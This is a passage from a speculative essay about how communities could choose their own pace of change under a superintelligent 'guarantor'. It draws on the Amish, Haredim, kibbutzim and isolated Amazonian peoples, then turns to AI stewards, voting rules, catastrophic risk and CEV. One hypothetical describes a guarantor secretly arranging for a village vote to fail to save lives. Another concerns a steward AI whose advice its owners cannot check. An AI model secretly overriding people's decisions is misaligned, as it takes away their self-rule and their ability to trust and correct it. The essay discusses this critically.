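The Amish, a group of Christian communities in North America, probably come closest to choosing a shared pace of change. Each church district of 20 to 40 households has its own rules, which members affirm before communion twice a year. Districts tend to judge a device by what it would do to the community, and they often compromise. Many let members ride in cars but not own them, for instance, or allow a telephone in a hut at the end of the lane.

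The Amish population is growing quickly. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates it at 421,200, 32% more than in 2017. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of the children join the church as young adults. With exactly five children and 85% joining, each generation would be 2.1 times the size of the last, which is close to the profile's report that the population doubles about every 20 years. In the past year the Amish founded 43 settlements in North America, and none closed.

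The Amish depend for resources on a wider economy they don't control. They sell furniture and produce to outsiders, and their growing families need land. The profile lists fertile farmland at a reasonable price first among the reasons for starting a new settlement. Another reason is to resolve a conflict over church leadership, so an Amish group that can't agree may split, much as the critics of Alexander's archipelago expected its communities to do. But the Amish have 3,285 districts and are still growing, so splitting doesn't have to end in communities of one or two people.

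The Amish depend on the United States and Canada for their safety and self-rule. As pacifists they provide no soldiers, and the two countries' police and armies protect them. American law also makes exceptions for them. The Supreme Court let their children leave school early, and since 1965 self-employed Amish people have been able to opt out of Social Security, the public pension scheme.

The 85% retention rate is encouraging, but young Amish people who stay give up only things like cars and college. They can still go to a modern hospital, and their neighbours live about as long and think about as fast as they do. Nobody knows how many would stay if joining the church meant dying several centuries early. With five children per woman, the Amish population would start to shrink if fewer than 40% stayed.

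### The Haredim in Israel

Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, resist change mainly in religion, education and family life. Many of the men study religious texts full-time instead of taking a job. Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel*, count about 1.45 million Haredim, or 14.3% of Israel's population. Their number grows by about 4.2% a year, and women have 6.5 children on average. Cahaner and Malach list modern medicine and living standards among the causes of this growth, so a community that is slow in most ways is growing partly because of a faster society's inventions.

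A slow community can keep its members and still gradually speed up. As this community has grown, the average number of children has fallen from 7.5 over about twenty years, and the share of adults who use the internet has risen from 28% in 2008 to 69%.

Haredim depend on public money much more than the Amish do. Only 54% of Haredi men have jobs, although 81% of the women do. A third of Haredi families are poor, compared with 14% of other Jewish families. On average, Haredi households pay a third as much in income tax, social security and health insurance as other households. The number of full-time religious students rose by 83% between 2013 and 2023, and Cahaner and Malach think this was probably because state support increased.

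The most bitter conflict is over military service. Cahaner and Malach report that only 2,560 men counted as Haredi joined the army in 2024, during a war, and that most of them no longer consider themselves ultra-Orthodox. *The Haredi community and Israel's national project* (University of Navarra, 2025) reports that the Supreme Court overturned the students' exemption in June 2024, and that a year later the army announced 54,000 draft notices for them. In July 2026 parliament temporarily banned the arrest of men who refused to serve (Nerozzi, *Knesset passes bill banning arrest of ultra-orthodox Jews who refuse to serve*, 2026).

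By December 2026 an ultra-Orthodox party was negotiating for a more lasting exemption from conscription. Israel National News' *How a draft exemption for haredi yeshiva students will become law* (2026) describes a plan for a basic law, which has a status close to that of a constitution, to permanently exempt men who study Torah and require everyone else to enlist. The Jerusalem Post's *Yashar, UTJ advance plans to enshrine haredi IDF draft exemption* reports that a senior source in the party said on 3 December that it had reached an agreement on conscription after overnight talks, but that one of its leaders said the rabbis had yet to make the final decision.

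Haredim can bargain this way because they vote. The two main ultra-Orthodox parties won 8.2% of the vote in 1992 and 14.1% in 2022. But the larger the community gets, the more an exemption burdens everyone else. Haredim could make up 40% of people eligible for military service by 2050, and the economy could be 10% smaller if they don't integrate, according to Tercatin in *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates*.

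A superintelligence would solve much of the practical problem, because it could support any number of students and wouldn't need soldiers. It might not remove the resentment, which is partly about fairness. As long as there are shared duties, such as giving evidence in court or sitting on the archipelago's councils, the people who do them will notice when others don't.

### The kibbutzim

The kibbutzim are Israeli communes whose members traditionally pooled everything they earned and shared it equally. Like a slow community, they asked capable members to stay when those members could do better elsewhere, though the kibbutzim were not especially slow themselves. In *The Limits of Equality*, Abramitzky (2007) argues that so many members stayed for so long because equal sharing protected them against illness and bad luck, and because anyone who left lost their share of the common property.

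Suppose half the members could earn 120 outside and the other half 80. Equal sharing gives everyone 100. If the houses, the dining hall and other common property are worth another 30 a year to each member, the more productive half get 130 by staying and have no reason to leave. If a financial crisis cuts the value of the property to 10, they get 110, less than the 120 they could earn outside. Once they leave, the remaining members have 80 + 10 = 90 each.

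Something like this happened in the late 1980s, when a financial crisis made many kibbutzim poorer. Abramitzky compared census records from 1983 and 1995, a period in which over 20% of members left. People with at least a high school education were 9.8 percentage points more likely to leave than others, and people in highly skilled jobs were over 8 points more likely. The few people who moved in from the cities had earned less than those who stayed there, even though the kibbutzim screened applicants. A village that relied on recruits might also attract people who were struggling elsewhere. That would be no reason to turn them away, but the village might not find a surgeon among them to replace one who left.

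Many kibbutzim survived by giving up equal sharing, the rule that had made them unusual. They kept their land and attracted residents. According to the Jerusalem Institute, only 29% still followed the cooperative model in about 2013, while the total kibbutz population was growing faster than Israel's. The village would be doing the same if it kept its name and its church but accepted the medicine of 2050.

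It is unclear whether skilled people would leave slow communities for the same reason. If machines did all skilled work, a surgeon could no longer earn more by moving to the city, and the incentive that Abramitzky measured would disappear. She might still leave for a longer life or a faster mind, which would be worth far more to her than higher wages were to kibbutz members. A slow community couldn't fairly keep her property to stop her from leaving, because people can choose their pace only if they can afford to leave.

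This history bears on a disagreement about whether wealth helps communities that live separately. In *Should Strong Gods Bet on GDP?* (2025), Scott Alexander argues that people who want close communities built around "strong gods" (shared loyalties such as religion) should welcome economic growth. He reasons that growth makes it cheaper to buy land, build on it and bring like-minded people together, and that richer people don't have to live wherever the jobs are.

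Evidence from the kibbutzim partly supports him. Abramitzky found that richer kibbutzim lost fewer members and were more likely to keep equal sharing, and that wealth explained more of the differences between kibbutzim than socialist ideology did. However, wealth kept members in because they would lose it by leaving. Growth in the whole economy also makes life outside more attractive. Between 1966 and 2000, kibbutz membership tended to do worse when the Israeli economy was growing fast, although the correlation was weak (−0.22).

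Wealth can also make neighbours need each other less. Haredim volunteer and give to their communities much more than other Israeli Jews do, and they rely more on family and community when money is short. If a superintelligence insured everybody against every misfortune, these ties would have less practical use. So Alexander's argument seems right about founding a community, which takes land and money, but less certain about keeping one together for two hundred years.

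### Isolated peoples in Brazil

Some Indigenous peoples in the Amazon avoid almost all contact with outsiders. Attempts at contact have generally ended in tragedy, and since 1987 Brazil's rule has been to protect these peoples from a distance, though some people still argue for contact (Rossini, *Por que o Brasil não faz contato com povos indígenas isolados?*, 2026). Funai, the federal agency for Indigenous peoples, watches their land by satellite, restricts access to it and sets up health barriers around it (Oliveira, *Brasil tem 115 registros de povos indígenas isolados*, 2026). It doesn't send them aid. Funai has records of 115 such groups, and the state has confirmed 29 of them.

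Uncontacted Indigenous peoples govern themselves more completely than the Amish do, but they are much less safe. Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025) gives an estimate by the campaign group Survival International that half of these groups could be wiped out within ten years unless governments and companies act. Nine in ten face unwanted contact from industries such as logging, mining and oil. Ordinary infections are also especially dangerous to people with little exposure to them.

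In November 2026 about 20 isolated Awá people approached a government post in the state of Maranhão. ABC News' *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous people in Brazil raises concerns over safety* (2026) reports that they apparently asked for yams and took them back into the forest. Nobody knows why they came, but illegal loggers and hunters have been entering their territory for decades. Members of the neighbouring Guajajara people patrol the territory, and attackers have killed some of their community.

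Isolated peoples have little to offer a government that neglects them. Critics quoted in PBS's *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* think governments give these groups low priority because they don't vote and because other people want their land. The Amish have customers and the Haredim have seats in parliament, but the Awá depend almost entirely on other people's sense of duty.

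Oliveira quotes the anthropologist Glenn Shepard, who says that some groups have avoided all outsiders since rubber barons enslaved and killed Amazonian peoples around 1900. These groups may have good reasons to stay away without knowing much about what they are missing, so it would be misleading to call their isolation a choice of pace. Nobody can ask them what they want without ending that isolation, so Brazil's government has to guess from their behaviour. After the Awá visit, the ministry warned that one brief encounter does not mean a group has chosen permanent contact.

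### Whether competition removes slow people

The United States, Israel and Brazil are all far less powerful than a superintelligence. Brazil can't keep loggers out of a forest it has promised to protect, which a superintelligence could probably do with ease. But the three countries' limits have also helped the communities inside them. Americans outside the Amish church can't think a thousand times faster than people in it, and they still buy Amish furniture. If outsiders could do everything better and faster, slow communities might lose out even if nobody wished them harm.

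Bostrom gave an early version of this argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagines a future in which some beings spend part of their time and income on things that make life worth living, such as friendship and play, while others spend everything on growing and copying themselves. If nothing restrains the second group, it gradually comes to own nearly everything, without attacking anyone, because it grows faster.

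The argument is right that a group that grows more slowly ends up with almost none of the total wealth. But in the earlier calculation, the slow communities were 2.7 times as rich after 50 years as at the start, even though they held only 0.25% of all wealth. A shrinking share would destroy them only if something else also happened. For example, they might be unable to afford land, as with the farm, or richer people might change the laws or take what they want.

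*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that states and companies treat people reasonably well partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose that reason, and voters and consumers lose their power to correct them. The paper is about humanity as a whole, but slow communities would probably lose their usefulness to institutions first.

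*The Invisibility Hypothesis* (Lechuga López and Lara, 2026) makes a similar argument about poorer countries. Colonial powers exploited people there because they needed their labour, but an economy run by AI could bypass those people. People whose work leaves no records that a machine can check may also lose access to credit, insurance and contracts. This is a position paper that argues such exclusion is possible but doesn't measure it, and the people it concerns never chose to be slow. But the village could have the same problem if, for example, no outside insurer would deal with a villager who keeps her accounts in a paper ledger.

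Trade protects a community as well as bringing it income, because people who need what it makes have a reason to leave it alone. Slow communities might still have something to offer. Some outsiders might pay for bread baked by an unaltered human, and if an alteration harmed people in an unforeseen way, unaltered people would be useful for comparison. But a competent superintelligence would make such surprises rare, and neither service seems important enough to guarantee anyone's safety.

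These arguments describe what happens when nobody is in charge, or when the people in charge respond only to incentives. Bostrom's own remedy is a "singleton", a single agency at the highest level of decision-making that can control this kind of competition. He thinks it could be a democratic world government or a superintelligence. A benevolent guarantor would be one example, and it wouldn't need a selfish reason to protect people who are of no use to it.

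### AI stewards for slow owners

Slow people may be able to keep their share without such a protector. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, discusses the assumption that whatever an AI with bad aims could do to gain influence over the long-run future, people with similar resources and equally capable AI helpers could do too. If so, people don't have to be fast or clever themselves to keep up, because their helpers can copy whatever works.

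For the village, this means hiring an AI as a steward. The villagers would put their wealth in an outside fund, which the steward would invest at the frontier while they lived as before. If slow communities started with 10% of all wealth, earned 10% a year like everyone else and spent none of the fund, they would still have 10% after 50 years. If they withdrew 1% of the fund each year, so that it grew by about 9%, their share would fall to 6.6%, but they would be 74 times as rich as when they started and could outbid most people for a neighbouring valley.

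A slow village could live off the profits of a superintelligence, much as the Amish ride in cars that other people own. Some villages would refuse, because a community that objects to superintelligent minds might not want their money. It would also be hard to keep a simple life going for generations with a fortune that any majority could vote to spend.

A steward can copy a rival's investments more easily than the rival's freedom to move. Villagers want a particular valley, the bodies they have now and neighbours who live as they do. An upload with backups on several continents can take risks that would kill them, and it is much harder to threaten. The assumption that a steward can keep up by copying its rivals works best for people who want influence they can use later for any purpose. It works less well for people who want to stay slow, because they already want specific things, and much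 of what they want can't be moved.

The villagers would also have to trust a steward they can't check. If it advised them to sell the eastern fields, no villager could tell whether the advice was good. This worry is small if the superintelligence is benevolent, but there could still be a conflict of interest, because the same system might serve as the village's steward, the city's steward and the guarantor who settles their disputes. It could run separate agents with separate duties, as a large law firm keeps lawyers with opposing clients from sharing information, but the villagers would have only its assurance that the agents were separate.

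### What a guarantor can secure

A powerful and benevolent guarantor could meet some of the five conditions directly. It could keep out intruders, control diseases, and guarantee the village's land and income for as long as anyone lived there. Exchange would then hardly matter, because the village wouldn't need customers to stay safe or fed.

The guarantor couldn't secure members in the same way, because it would have to stop people from leaving, hide the alternatives from their children or create new people to live in the village. If people who know what the city offers keep moving there, the village will eventually close, and it isn't clear that anybody has a complaint. The last forty residents would lose something they love, and the guarantor should look after them and might help them find people who want to join. But nobody is obliged to live there for their sake. They would have a much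 stronger complaint if a land tax had forced the others out, or if the others had left because the only school closed.

Self-rule is harder to judge. Outsiders try to keep the isolated Awá safe by deciding who may enter the forest and what counts as an emergency. Ortiz (2026), in *Resistência Awá-Guajá e a face oculta do indigenismo tutelar contemporâneo*, criticises Brazil's guardianship of such peoples and wants the public to discuss the land, politics and institutions that the Awá depend on instead of being curious about how they live. A village under a superintelligence might similarly be able to make its own rules about screens and medicine only because an outside power let it.

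Even a benevolent guarantor would be a problem on the philosopher Philip Pettit's view. He holds that people are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that person is kind and never does. By that standard, a slave is unfree even with a gentle master, and a village that a guarantor could abolish tomorrow isn't really self-governing, however sure everyone is that it won't.

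One reply is that this would be true of everyone. The archipelago's common authority has to be stronger than any community in it, so the city's self-rule also depends on that authority's restraint. If dependence on a protector makes a community a reserve, then every community in the archipelago is one. This is a fair answer to the claim that only the slow would live by permission, but not a very comforting one. The village would still have one disadvantage, because people in the city might understand some of what the authority does and object in time, while the villagers would have to take other people's word for it.

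Some arrangements would reduce this dependence. The villagers could own their land and their fund outright, instead of receiving an allowance that the guarantor sets each year. A charter could require many communities to agree before anyone changed the village's rights, which would give the village allies. None of these arrangements would physically stop a superintelligence that decided to ignore them. But a benevolent one might bind itself to such rules if it thought people were better off not living by its permission. It could, for example, build its successors so that they couldn't break the rules.

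The villagers could learn more from how the guarantor responds to a decision it thinks is foolish. Suppose they want to close their clinic on Sundays, and the guarantor predicts that this will lead to two deaths in the next decade. They have some self-rule if it explains the risk and then lets them go ahead, but none if it secretly arranges for their vote to fail, even though that would save two lives.

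The guarantor would also have to let the village stop being slow. Outsiders often keep a reserve partly because they value what is in it, and many people in the city might be fond of the last place on Earth where life goes on as it did in 2026. If the villagers vote to move their limit to 2036, those people will lose something they can't get anywhere else. But the village doesn't exist for their sake, so the guarantor should still allow the change.

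## When one person's pace limits another's

A guarantor that secures a valley for the village also keeps the city out of it. If the city wanted the valley for ten thousand new citizens, protecting the village's slower pace has limited the city's faster one. Letting each person choose a pace doesn't resolve this conflict, so the guarantor has to decide whose claim counts for more.

### Three rules for one conflict

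Suppose an archipelago has a million voters, 100,000 of whom live in a fast-changing city. The city's residents have acquired new minds that are far better than anyone else's at writing songs, films and political arguments. The other 900,000 voters live in slower communities. Each community makes its own laws, but a common assembly settles matters such as airspace and the courts for disputes between communities. The communities also share much of their culture, because most people like the city's songs.

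Everyone still has one vote, but suppose the slower voters oppose a proposal by 540,000 to 360,000. If all 100,000 voters in the city support it and persuade one in six of the opponents, it passes by 550,000 to 450,000. A tenth of the population could win most votes this way without breaking any rule.

Suppose the new minds are worth 50 to each person in the city, or 5 million in total. Each person in the slower communities loses 3 from having less influence over culture and politics, or 2.7 million in total. The guarantor could let the slower communities bear this loss, hold the city back, or let the city go ahead only if it compensates them in full.

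| Rule | City (millions) | Slower communities (millions) | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower communities bear the loss | 5.0 | −2.7 | 2.3 |
| Guarantor holds the city back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| City compensates | 2.3 | 0 | 2.3 |

Letting the slower communities bear the loss is best for the city and requires the least of the guarantor, which only has to check that the city doesn't use force or deception. Even that could be difficult, because the guarantor would have to find out whether 90,000 voters changed their minds because the arguments were good or because the city knew which words would work on each of them. A city that wanted to abuse the rule would call everything it did persuasion. The city would also have no reason to stop if each slower person lost 6 instead of 3, even though their total loss of 5.4 million would exceed its gain.

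Holding the city back preserves the slower voters' influence but gives up everything the new minds would have achieved. The guarantor has to decide how much influence amounts to domination and predict which minds would gain that much. Slower voters could abuse this by treating any eloquent opponent as a threat. They might do better to sell their permission, since any price between 2.7 and 5 million would leave both sides better off. But if each of the 900,000 had a veto, some would probably hold out for more and prevent the sale.

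Compensation looks best on these figures, because nobody loses and the city stops voluntarily when the harm exceeds the gain. However, the guarantor has to measure each person's loss, and people who expect payment have a reason to exaggerate. Claims averaging more than about 5.6 would stop the change. A superintelligence could detect deliberate exaggeration, but even sincere complaints can be a poor measure of loss. In his Nobel lecture, the economist Amartya Sen (1999) recalls a 1944 survey of Bengal, after a famine, in which widowers complained a great deal about their health and widows hardly at all. He thinks that people who are used to deprivation often don't report it. A guarantor that paid according to complaints would therefore give least to communities that were used to being ignored, and the city could pay less by taking over slowly enough for people to get used to it.

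As with the tax on pace, money might be worth little to the people who receive it, so the city could give them back some influence instead. It could, for instance, require a majority among slower voters as well as overall to change the common laws. In the example, those voters end up evenly divided, so the proposal would fail.

Different rules probably suit culture and politics. Nobody owes the village's songwriters an audience, and the village can refuse to play city songs it dislikes, so it seems fair to let slower communities bear the loss of listeners. But slower communities can't refuse to obey a common law. Requiring a separate majority among slower voters for such laws would restrict the city much less than banning its new minds, though those voters could abuse the requirement by blocking useful laws until the city paid them.

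All three rules leave open what counts as a loss. Some of the slower people may never hear the city's arguments but feel disgusted that altered minds exist. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses a similar case from Bernard Williams, in which a prejudiced majority finds it very disagreeable even to know that a minority is present. If such feelings count, those of a large enough majority can justify removing the minority. R. M. Hare replied that real prejudice would never be intense enough, but Chang points out that a larger majority can always make up for weaker feelings. If there were 900,000 slower people, a loss of 5.6 each from disgust would outweigh everything the city gains, and if there were nine million, 0.56 each would be enough.

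### One dose and two people

A guarantor might try to avoid this by letting people decide about their own minds and otherwise giving them whatever they all agree on. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed that it can't always do both. He assumed a modest kind of liberty: if you want pink walls, society should let you have them even if most people would like your walls to be white. He also assumed the Pareto principle, that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the first is better. His example involved a prude, a lewd man and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

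The same problem arises with a single dose of a mind enhancement. A traditionalist would most like nobody to take it. If somebody must, he would rather take it himself than have an enthusiast take it, because he trusts himself not to use it much. The enthusiast would most like the traditionalist to take it and be converted. Failing that, he would rather take it himself than have nobody take it.

| Two outcomes compared | Who decides | Better outcome |
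|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it, or the traditionalist does | The traditionalist, about his own mind | Nobody takes it |
| Nobody takes it, or the enthusiast does | The enthusiast, about his own mind | The enthusiast takes it |
| The traditionalist takes it, or the enthusiast does | Both, because they agree | The traditionalist takes it |

These judgements form a cycle. The enthusiast taking the dose is better than nobody taking it, nobody taking it is better than the traditionalist taking it, and the traditionalist taking it is better than the enthusiast taking it. Whichever outcome the guarantor picks, another is better under the rules it has adopted.

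Knowing the two men's minds perfectly would not resolve the paradox. Sen argues in his Nobel lecture that comparing the strength of people's preferences can't resolve it, because your claim to decide about your private life doesn't depend on whether you feel more strongly than your neighbours do. Redefining freedom may not resolve it either. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* (List 2004) argues that Pettit's account of freedom as having no master is open to a version of the same paradox.

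One reply is to discount preferences about other people's lives. The traditionalist doesn't want the dose in his own head and the enthusiast does, so the enthusiast should have it. The majority's disgust would be discounted too. But both men would prefer another available outcome, and the guarantor would have to decide which of their motives concern other people. Chang would let people's moral views count where they concern what those people want for themselves. Someone could object to a public display of pornography, for example, but not to a neighbour's reading it at home. By the same reasoning, the traditionalist could ask for a tavern without enhanced customers but could not object to enhancement elsewhere. His fear that an enhanced enthusiast will outvote him is harder to classify, because it concerns both the enthusiast's mind and his own share of power.

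The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed letting the two make a contract. The traditionalist promises to take the dose, the enthusiast promises not to, and both get an outcome they prefer to the one they would reach separately. Chang defends this solution, and reports other writers' argument that a liberal society should respect people's freedom to trade their rights. (With only one dose, the traditionalist could get the same result without a contract by taking it first. But a superintelligence that can make one dose can presumably make another for the enthusiast, so he needs the promise.)

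A contract is much less attractive for a change to the mind than for a book. The traditionalist still wants nobody to take the dose, so he has a reason to back out once the enthusiast has promised. If he did, the guarantor would have to alter his mind while he asked it not to. The enthusiast's motive is also a problem. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes a version of Sen's story in which the lewd man wants to corrupt the prude more than he wants to enjoy the book himself. And if people can sell a promise not to enhance themselves, someone who never wanted to do so could threaten to do it until the neighbours paid.

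Nozick answered that rights come first. People exercise their rights as they choose, and society can use an agreed ranking only to settle what those choices leave open. The enthusiast takes the dose, even though both men would have preferred something else. This rule is simple to apply, but it assumes we already know what rights people have. The guarantor couldn't use it to decide whether a right to a better mind includes a right to win every vote with it.

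Sen thinks neither liberty nor agreement should always take priority. He suggests considering people's desires and also their political values, including which trade-offs between liberty and agreement they would endorse. The traditionalist might hate the thought of an enhanced enthusiast and still believe that the law should ignore his feelings about it. If so, the guarantor can ignore them with his approval. But people may disagree about these trade-offs too.

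For changes to the mind, it seems best to let each man decide for himself, even if the other dislikes his choice. The guarantor could enforce a promise not to take the dose, as it could enforce mutual promises to go slower, but it should not force anyone to take it. Both men will sometimes regret the outcome, but forcing someone to change his character would be worse.

### Dangers that cross every boundary

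The enthusiast's dose does little harm to the traditionalist, unless the traditionalist objects to what goes on in someone else's mind. But a fast-changing community could design a plague or create a new mind it can't control, and either could kill him whatever his views. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge with a family in the back, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver's willingness to take the risk gives him no right to impose it on his passengers.

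Even people who put liberty first can accept a limit here. John Stuart Mill, whom Chang quotes, thought society could force people to act against their will only to prevent harm to others, and a plague is clearly such a harm. Compensation doesn't work, because there may be nobody left to pay or receive it. If other communities had to bear the loss, their people would die from an experiment they had refused to join.

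Risks that look small to each community can also add up. Suppose 1,000 communities each run experiments with an independent one-in-100,000 chance per year of killing everyone. A member of one community might reasonably accept the risk from its experiments, which is far smaller than the ordinary risk of dying that year. But over a century the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99999^100,000, or about 63%. Someone has to limit the total risk, which no community can do alone.

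Yudkowsky suggested that an AI acting for humanity should need less agreement to prevent something than to steer everyone towards a particular future, which would make such limits easier to impose than other collective decisions. In his example, the people we would eventually grow into will probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't yet understand. That would be a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have, though not to fill our lives with them. Before finishing the essay, he moved this rule out of the core of his proposal because he feared it could make later improvements too hard to adopt.

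The limit should be as narrow as the danger allows. The guarantor could forbid making the plague and inspect laboratories without forbidding anyone to think faster. This gets harder if a much faster mind could design a plague without a laboratory, or hide the work from inspectors. The guarantor would then have to keep its abilities well ahead of everyone else's, or limit how capable anyone's mind may become. A limit on minds would restrict far more people than the few who wanted weapons, so the guarantor should first try to stay ahead.

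### People who die waiting

Delay also harms people. Suppose that the research needed to cure ageing also makes it easier to design a plague, and the guarantor stops everyone from doing it until it is safer. At today's death rate, a year's delay could mean up to 62 million more deaths, or about 0.75% of the people now alive. If we count only the lives of people now alive, and count them equally, that year is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.75 percentage points. A year of safety work that cuts that chance from 5% to 2% easily meets this threshold, but a second year that cuts it from 2% to 1.5% does not.

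Bostrom finds a similar pattern in more detailed models of when to launch superintelligence. If safety improves quickly at first and then more slowly, the best pause often lasts months or a few years. Giving extra weight to the worst-off generally shortens this pause, since the old and the sick are less able to wait.

Healthy people may also misjudge what they are asking of others. Bostrom cites a study that asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year of life they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. People answering on the patients' behalf systematically underestimated how reluctant the patients were to lose time. So a majority of forty-year-olds who want a slower pace should not assume that eighty-year-olds have had enough of life and won't mind a delay.

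However, the case for short delays depends heavily on counting only people now alive. Bostrom's earlier work found that very long delays could in theory be best if future generations count too, because a catastrophe would prevent all of their lives. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls it abhorrent to argue for faster AI development in present circumstances. He is objecting to a race in which the AI itself might kill everyone, so his objection applies less once a benevolent superintelligence exists, though it applies fully to a fast community that wants to build an even more capable mind. A count of lives also misses some harms of speed. When a reader pointed out that people may want to live in a world they understand, Bostrom agreed that his calculation leaves such wishes out.

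A benevolent superintelligence could often avoid the choice by doing the dangerous research itself and giving people the cure without the method. A city scientist who wanted to discover the cure herself would be disappointed, but nobody would die for lack of it. The hard cases are treatments that anyone could turn into weapons by studying them. The guarantor could provide some of these in clinics it controls, where patients could be treated without taking any of the treatment home.

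Limits can remain after the reasons for them are gone, though. Bostrom lists several ways a pause on AI could go wrong, including a brief moratorium becoming a permanent ban and enforcement making the world more totalitarian. A benevolent guarantor would protect better against totalitarian enforcement than against a permanent ban, because a majority that prefers a slower pace might sincerely keep voting for one more year. A universal limit should specify the danger it addresses and end on a fixed date unless the guarantor can show that the danger remains.

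### Whether to start from individuals or from everyone

Someone has to choose these rules for how people's choices combine, and individuals deciding only about their own lives can't do it. The traditionalist can decide what happens to his own mind, but not whether a contract between two people binds them or whether the city must pay for its influence.

Yudkowsky's main reason for basing CEV on humanity as a whole is that a collective process can later hand all choices to individuals, but an individual one can't later become collective. He calls this "a one-way hatch". He thinks that granting each person's wishes separately might be a good final arrangement, but not a starting one. Before an AI could do that, its programmers would have to define what an individual is and what happens when two individuals' wishes conflict. If nobody then has authority over anything except their own affairs,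 nobody can correct those definitions.

Suppose the programmers count each uploaded copy of a person as a new citizen with an equal share of the land. A century later, one man has made a billion copies of himself, and almost everybody else regrets this definition of a citizen. They could change it through a collective process, but a purely individual process would require the consent of the copies, whose land is at stake and who have no reason to agree.

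Yudkowsky seems right that an arrangement can't be purely individual and still be easy to correct, even if the programmers let individuals amend the rules by agreement. If amendments require everyone to agree, a single person can block any change. Even if each of 10,000 people independently had a 99.9% chance of agreeing, they would all agree only about once in 22,000 attempts. If amendments require only some people to agree, those people can change the rules for others, and the process has become collective.

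He is less convincing about the move from collective to individual choice. A collective process *can* hand choice to individuals, but a majority that enjoys its power may not want to. Yudkowsky imagines that only 20% of people turn out to care about being nice, even after the AI has worked out what everyone would want if they knew more. The other 80% might vote to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, since this would not harm the voters. They might also vote to exclude the 20% from all later decisions. He calls this "a real possibility" under CEV.

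A majority could abuse its power over pace just as easily. Slower people might forbid anyone to become much cleverer than themselves, or a fast majority might decide that villages waste good land. CEV offers minorities some protection because it considers how strong and clear a wish is, as well as how many people hold it. Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, confused one held by 60%. But this also gives weight to a majority whose disgust is strong and clear, and he later thought that if one side won by enough, it might have to be allowed to rewrite the process itself.

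A critic with libertarian views asked Yudkowsky about this. Yudkowsky asked in reply whether a small minority's idea of an inalienable right should have power over people who don't share it. "Not over me, but over themselves", the critic answered. Yudkowsky said that even that would mean choosing an individual arrangement on humanity's behalf. He also refused to write a bill of rights into the starting process, because he expected to get at least three rights wrong if he listed ten. He guessed that humanity would add a bill of rights itself. As a possible safeguard, he suggested a Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could stop the AI but not change its plans.

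A Last Judge might stop a plan to torture people but would be less useful against a small injustice in an otherwise good world, because it could only reject the whole outcome. A better compromise might be to start with collective decisions and a few temporary rights. For the first thirty years, say, nobody could alter anyone's mind without consent, prevent anyone from leaving a community, or take away anyone's vote. If Yudkowsky is right that three rights in ten would be mistakes, people would have to live with those mistakes for thirty years, whereas a minority that lost its vote on the first day might never get it back. He would probably reply that choosing these rights still gives the programmers too much power. But starting without them is also a choice, and it favours whoever is in the majority.

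### Viatopia

William MacAskill's "viatopia" is another attempt to begin well without knowing where to end up. He describes it in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, an essay published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. A viatopia is an intermediate stage at which a society has good prospects of reaching a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. MacAskill compares its inhabitants to people lost in the wilderness, who may not know where to go but know that they should climb to higher ground and look around.

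He contrasts this with designing an ideal society, which people have repeatedly done badly, and with solving only the most urgent problems one by one. The second approach gives too little guidance when many large problems arrive together. For instance, it can't help people decide whether to speed up AI to cure disease or slow down to become wiser.

MacAskill's exact definition of a viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If such an outcome were worth 100 and every other outcome were worth nothing, a society with a 50% chance of reaching it would just qualify. Nobody could calculate this today, so he also gives a provisional list of things that would help, including abundance, a very low risk of catastrophe, keeping many futures possible, and discussions in which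 better arguments win over time.

CEV is a procedure for an AI to follow, while viatopia is a standard for judging societies, including ones that people run without an AI in charge. The standard clearly supports limits on plagues and uncontrolled minds, which could close off every good future. It also counts against letting the city's new minds dominate the common assembly if they win through skill at persuasion rather than better arguments. It is less helpful for deciding what the city should pay, because several ways of dividing the gains might leave equally good futures within reach.

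MacAskill mentions Nozick's framework and Alexander's archipelago as possible versions of viatopia. In his own similar proposal, people's free choices would lead to the best societies winning out over time. This depends on people joining societies because they are good, not because the alternatives have become unbearable. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with a permanent choice of pace. If the fast societies win, the slow ones lose their members, and this could count as a success under a standard based only on the quality of the whole future.

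Viatopia also leaves open who helps work out where to go. An earlier version of the idea, the "long reflection", was a safe and stable period in which humanity would debate what a good life is before committing itself. MacAskill now thinks this might not take long in calendar time, since superintelligence would provide so much thinking. A shorter debate would mean that fewer people die waiting. But the villagers could hardly join a debate that fast minds finish in a month, and they might reasonably ask for a decade to read the arguments before anyone makes an irreversible decision.
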